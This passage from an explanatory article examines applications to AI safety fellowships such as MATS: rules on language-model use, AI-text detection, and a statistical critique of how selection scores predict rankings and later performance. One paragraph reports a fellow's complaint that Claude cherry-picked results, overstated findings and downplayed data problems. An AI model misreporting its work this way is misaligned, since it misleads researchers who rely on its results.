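Practising how to defend and extend a project is more useful. An applicant who ran the probe experiment should be able to explain why the text classifier was a fair comparison, what a 10-point gap would have meant and which experiment they would run with another week. Some programmes also use recorded interviews, where nobody can ask the applicant to clarify. In ERA's, yeedrag had 30 seconds to think and five minutes to answer. For its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS, a think tank in Washington, uses a short recorded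 interview and a written task before a live interview.

Good candidates should still expect rejections at this stage. One MATS mentor in 2024 planned to interview nine of 200 candidates and accept one.

### Rules on language models

The rules on using language models differ sharply, even within MATS. MATS now bans them by default, but Nanda "strongly" recommended them for his 2025 research task to see how applicants would perform with the tools they would really use. He held applicants responsible for the quality of their code and prose, and *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* warns that he will reject write-ups that "read like LLM slop".

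Both rules make sense, because a personal answer should show how the applicant thinks and a research task what they can get done.

Anthropic's general hiring guidance falls between the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the company dropped an earlier ban in July 2025, and Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages candidates to use Claude to refine their ideas but not to replace them. Applicants to its fellowships should check the instructions on their form.

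Breaking a ban is risky, and even text that follows the rules may look suspicious. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, also from the unsigned analysis, reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) in the summer 2026 round. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose reasoning about AI risks was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose reasoning was judged entirely human. The analysts couldn't tell whether reviewers had penalised the flagged text or it was simply worse. They also warn of false alarms, especially for people who write in a second language and use software to edit their English. Keeping dated drafts would give an honest applicant something to show if a programme asked.

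Where a programme allows applicants to use AI models, they still have to check the work. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a MATS fellow complains that Claude cherry-picked results, made claims that the experiments didn't support and played down problems with the data. This is one person's experience, but an applicant who submits a write-up with these faults unchecked may have to defend it in an interview.

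People applying to several programmes can save time by reusing answers, as yeedrag did, because many forms have similar questions. It is safest to write first for the programme with the strictest rules on AI use, since answers written without a model are acceptable almost anywhere. Reusing an answer that was polished with Claude for another application could break MATS's rules.

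## Whether finished work predicts selection and later performance

The advice to produce finished work depends on the claims that finished work helps applicants get selected and that applicants who have it go on to do better research. The first claim could be true without the second, because selectors can agree on what they like and still be wrong about whether it predicts better research.

MATS has published some results on the second claim. In its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of alumni had published research on AI alignment during or since the programme. But the analysis doesn't compare them with applicants MATS rejected, and 78% of respondents thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, so the 68% figure partly measures the programme's effect.

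*MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026, is more useful because it links applications to what happened afterwards. One page, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, cites an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI model probably did some of the work. The summaries sometimes contradict the tables, which are safer to rely on.

### How to read the figures

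The analysts mostly measure selection by whether at least one stream ranked an applicant, which isn't the same as receiving an offer. In summer 2026, streams ranked 189 people and MATS made about 120 offers.

The analysts use a statistic called AUC to measure how well a score predicts this outcome. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every ranked applicant scored higher than every unranked one.

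For performance, the studies mostly use correlations, which show how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings match perfectly, 0 means there is no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Both statistics can be misleading when everyone in the group has already passed a cut, a problem known as range restriction. Airlines only hire pilots who see well, so eyesight probably does very little to predict which of an airline's pilots fly best, but airlines still need to screen applicants for it.

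For MATS's overall score on the empirical track, the analysts found an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants but only 0.68 among the 791 who reached the streams. The first figure is inflated because the score largely determined who reached the streams, and only those applicants could be ranked. The second is a fairer measure of how well the score matched the streams' judgement, but it leaves out most of the weakest applicants, who may have been correctly screened out.

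### Working through the score

The score combines research skills, technical execution and soft skills, and discounts research from less relevant fields. Suppose an applicant has ratings of 4 for research skills, 2.8 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills, where 4 is the maximum. If the research is directly relevant to the chosen streams, the score is

0.50 × (4 × 1.00) + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.43

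and if it comes from a distant field, the score is

0.50 × (4 × 0.60) + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.63

The second applicant loses a lot but would still be slightly above the average for people who reached the streams, which is about 2.5. Someone could get through with an excellent record in a distant field, but probably not with a mediocre one.

MATS chose these weights by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights best matched the streams' actual choices. The weight on research skills rose from 50% to 57%, mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. That drop is odd for a track about running experiments on AI models, and may only mean that the other ratings already covered the same ability. The new weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, a small gain for weights fitted to the same choices they were meant to predict.

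The research rating is the closest thing in the score to a measure of finished work, though a doctorate may have raised it too.

### What the streams chose

The table shows how well several measures predicted whether a stream ranked someone in summer 2026. The groups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Measure | Applicants | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of AI safety activity | 2,203 | 0.525 |
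| Writing test, policy and governance | 82 | 0.533 |
| Coding test, empirical applicants who reached the streams | 676 | 0.606 |
| Research-taste test, empirical | 393 | 0.634 |
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | 2,199 | 0.646 |
| Research-skills rating, policy and governance | 423 | 0.790 |

The number of activities was almost useless as a predictor. Using it to choose between two people would give the right answer in about 52 or 53 of 100 random pairs. The analysts think this is because the count doesn't measure depth, so someone with one substantial research programme can look the same as someone with several superficial ones.

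Applicants' views about risk predicted selection better. MATS asked applicants to put AI risks in order and scored how closely their answers matched a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the closest-matching fifth and 3.8% of those in the furthest. Since ordering the risks takes only minutes, this is evidence against the view that only finished work counts. But the question probably measures familiarity with the field's opinions more than sincerity, and applicants could learn the expected order if it became known.

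The research-taste test asked people to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. The test predicted the streams' choices about as well as the overall score did for the same people. Test grades and overall scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something the written record doesn't show. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because streams decided whether to use the test, and any mentor who saw the results could have ranked the people who did well.

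Graders also judged that 24 people had used AI tools to cheat on it. These 24 people scored as high on average as the top group, but streams ranked only three of them.

The strongest result in the table comes from policy and governance. In MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with low ratings for research skills, compared with 32 of the other 332. The writing test looks weaker, but it covered only 82 people and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.69, so it could be worthless or fairly good.

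MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the coding test added almost nothing to the overall score, though it occasionally helped an applicant whom the score would have ruled out. MATS advanced 14 people to the streams because of their coding results. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the usual way.

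MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants may have produced better work between rounds. But people who came close the first time may also have been more likely to reapply, and familiarity with the form may have helped. The analysis couldn't separate these explanations because it had no data on how far each person had got previously.

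### What predicted mentors' ratings

MATS mentors rate their fellows on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analysis used earlier cohorts because mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 cohort.

The clearest mismatch between selection and performance is in the coding test, supplied by CodeSignal. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to pre-screen more applicants for software engineering. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that coding scores predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but their correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

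This finding is weaker evidence than the analysts suggest when they call it robust and recommend dropping the test or giving it less weight. In the second of these cohorts, only 72 of 894 applicants with coding scores got in, so range restriction could be severe. Selection can even produce a negative correlation where none exists among all applicants. Someone admitted with a mediocre coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent paper, which may also have helped them in the fellowship. With about 70 fellows, chance also typically moves a correlation by around 0.12 in either direction.

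Mentors therefore have good reason to give little weight to small differences between high coding scores, but much less reason to think that someone who can't code would have done just as well.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also used many parts of the application together to predict mentors' ratings. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across the three cohorts. The summary gives a maximum of about 25%, but two of the three figures are higher. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* also gives different sample sizes for two of the cohorts.

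Even the table's figures are probably too high. A model with several predictors always explains some variation by chance, and more when there are few people. The first cohort had 57 fellows and apparently five predictors: the coding score, education level and three counts of skills. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation on average, so the 8% may be due to chance. The later cohorts had four more predictors. A standard correction lowers the three figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

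These totals combine education with everything else, so they can't show that degrees are useless. The analysts found that no single feature, including degrees and publications, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

The four predictors added in the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation, on their own explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort and 9.0 the one before). Counts of skills that a language model had extracted from CVs explained only 5% and 6%, barely more than chance. This suggests that a judgement of what someone did predicts ratings better than a count of the skills they mention. It isn't a fair comparison of people and machines, because MATS's full automated score uses much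 more than these counts.

References are a similar case. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. In the previous cohort, fellows with such a referee also had slightly higher mentor ratings, averaging 7.65 against 7.31. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that this added no information beyond the reviewers' four scores. Perhaps having a referee in the field mostly shows that the applicant has already done relevant work there.

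### How good the ratings are

A mentor's rating is one busy person's opinion after a few months, and the mentor often chose the fellow. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments may also rate the fellow's commitment more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect.

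MATS also has reviewers grade the research plans that fellows write during the programme, but these grades correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are two versions of the plan) reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The grades also had almost no relationship with later publications.

If measures of good work disagree this much, no application could predict all of them well. Some of the unexplained variation must also come from things nobody knows when applicants apply, such as whether the mentor will have time and whether the project's first idea is false.

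MATS also compared its score with results on an external test, which don't depend on mentors' opinions. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 applicants took a five-hour research-engineering test at home, and their results had a correlation of only 0.05 with MATS's score. All of them had already passed several rounds of selection, so this is another comparison among fairly similar people.

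Selectors could get better evidence by giving a few places by lottery to applicants just below the usual cut-off, then comparing them with those just above it. This would use up some places and wouldn't reveal much about the weakest applicants, but it would give MATS performance data it lacks on people it would normally reject.

### Whether past papers predict later ones

The best evidence on finished work is about publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* predicted which fellows would publish after the programme with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. In the two cohorts that had reviewers' scores, the score for publication record contributed the most to the predictions.

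These AUCs are also too high, because the analysts tested each model on the same fellows they used to build it. One cohort had only 21 fellows, of whom 10 had published. People who have published before also know how to turn a project into a paper, so they may publish more without doing better research.

Research on academic careers suggests the same thing but has a similar weakness. Physics Magazine describes a study of 45,572 researchers in which postdocs were more likely to stay in academia if they published more than they had as graduate students. Universities hire people partly for their papers, so the study may mostly have measured what employers reward.

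Ordinary admissions to doctoral programmes don't seem to do much better. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) cites the economists Conley and Önder, who studied graduates of the top ten economics programmes in the United States and elsewhere. Six years after finishing, the median graduate had published the equivalent of almost no articles in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. The paper links this failure to the rise of pre-doctoral fellowships, which let professors see how people do research before they apply for a doctorate. But the finding covers only people who were admitted, and the rejected applicants might have published even less.

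### Free time and money

Asking for finished work favours people who have time to produce it. Someone with a job and young children might have four free hours a week. At that rate, a 12-hour project like the one Nanda sets takes three weeks, and a 200-hour project takes almost a year. A student with a free summer could finish the longer project in five weeks. The two may be equally able, but the student's application will probably look much stronger.

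Fellowship pay doesn't fix this because it starts only after selection. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, which makes it easier to accept a place but doesn't help applicants earn one. BlueDot's grants can help recipients earlier.

Defenders of finished work can reply that credentials are usually less fair, since a doctorate takes years, often on low pay, and can't be done in three weeks of evenings. That is a good reply to selectors who would go back to relying on degrees, but it doesn't help the parent competing with the student.

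Short work tests help more, but MATS gives them only to applicants who pass the first form, and by then some people with little free time will already have been rejected. Selectors could ask how long each project took and expect less from a 12-hour one. Applicants would be tempted to understate their hours, though a mentor who asks detailed questions about the work might catch some who do. A fixed task with a modest time limit, open to everyone at the start, would be fairer but would take far more staff time to mark.

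### When a publication is a credential

A publication record can also work much like a degree. Publishing in a respected venue depends partly on having a good supervisor, experienced co-authors and enough computing power. *'Pedigree is not destiny' when it comes to scholarly success* (2019) reports on a comparison of matched pairs of computer science faculty. The prestige of the university where they had trained had no measurable effect on how much they published or how often others cited them, but working somewhere more prestigious raised both. If that also holds for people early in their careers, a long list of papers partly reflects where someone has worked.

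The study found no advantage from a prestigious doctorate, so it doesn't support selecting people by their degrees either. Range restriction applies here too, because everyone in the study already had a faculty job.

Unlike a credential, a paper can be read to check whether the experiment supports the claim. A selector who only counts papers, or looks at where they appeared, is using them as credentials. But spending ten minutes reading the work of each of the 2,210 people who applied for summer 2026 would take one person about 368 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. Most programmes will need a shortcut in the first round.

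The shortcut needn't favour formal papers. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, LessWrong posts were the alumni's most common type of publication, and anyone can write one without a university or a famous co-author. MATS says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". A separate score for publication record works against that aim unless graders give a careful blog post as much credit as a conference paper reporting the same experiments.
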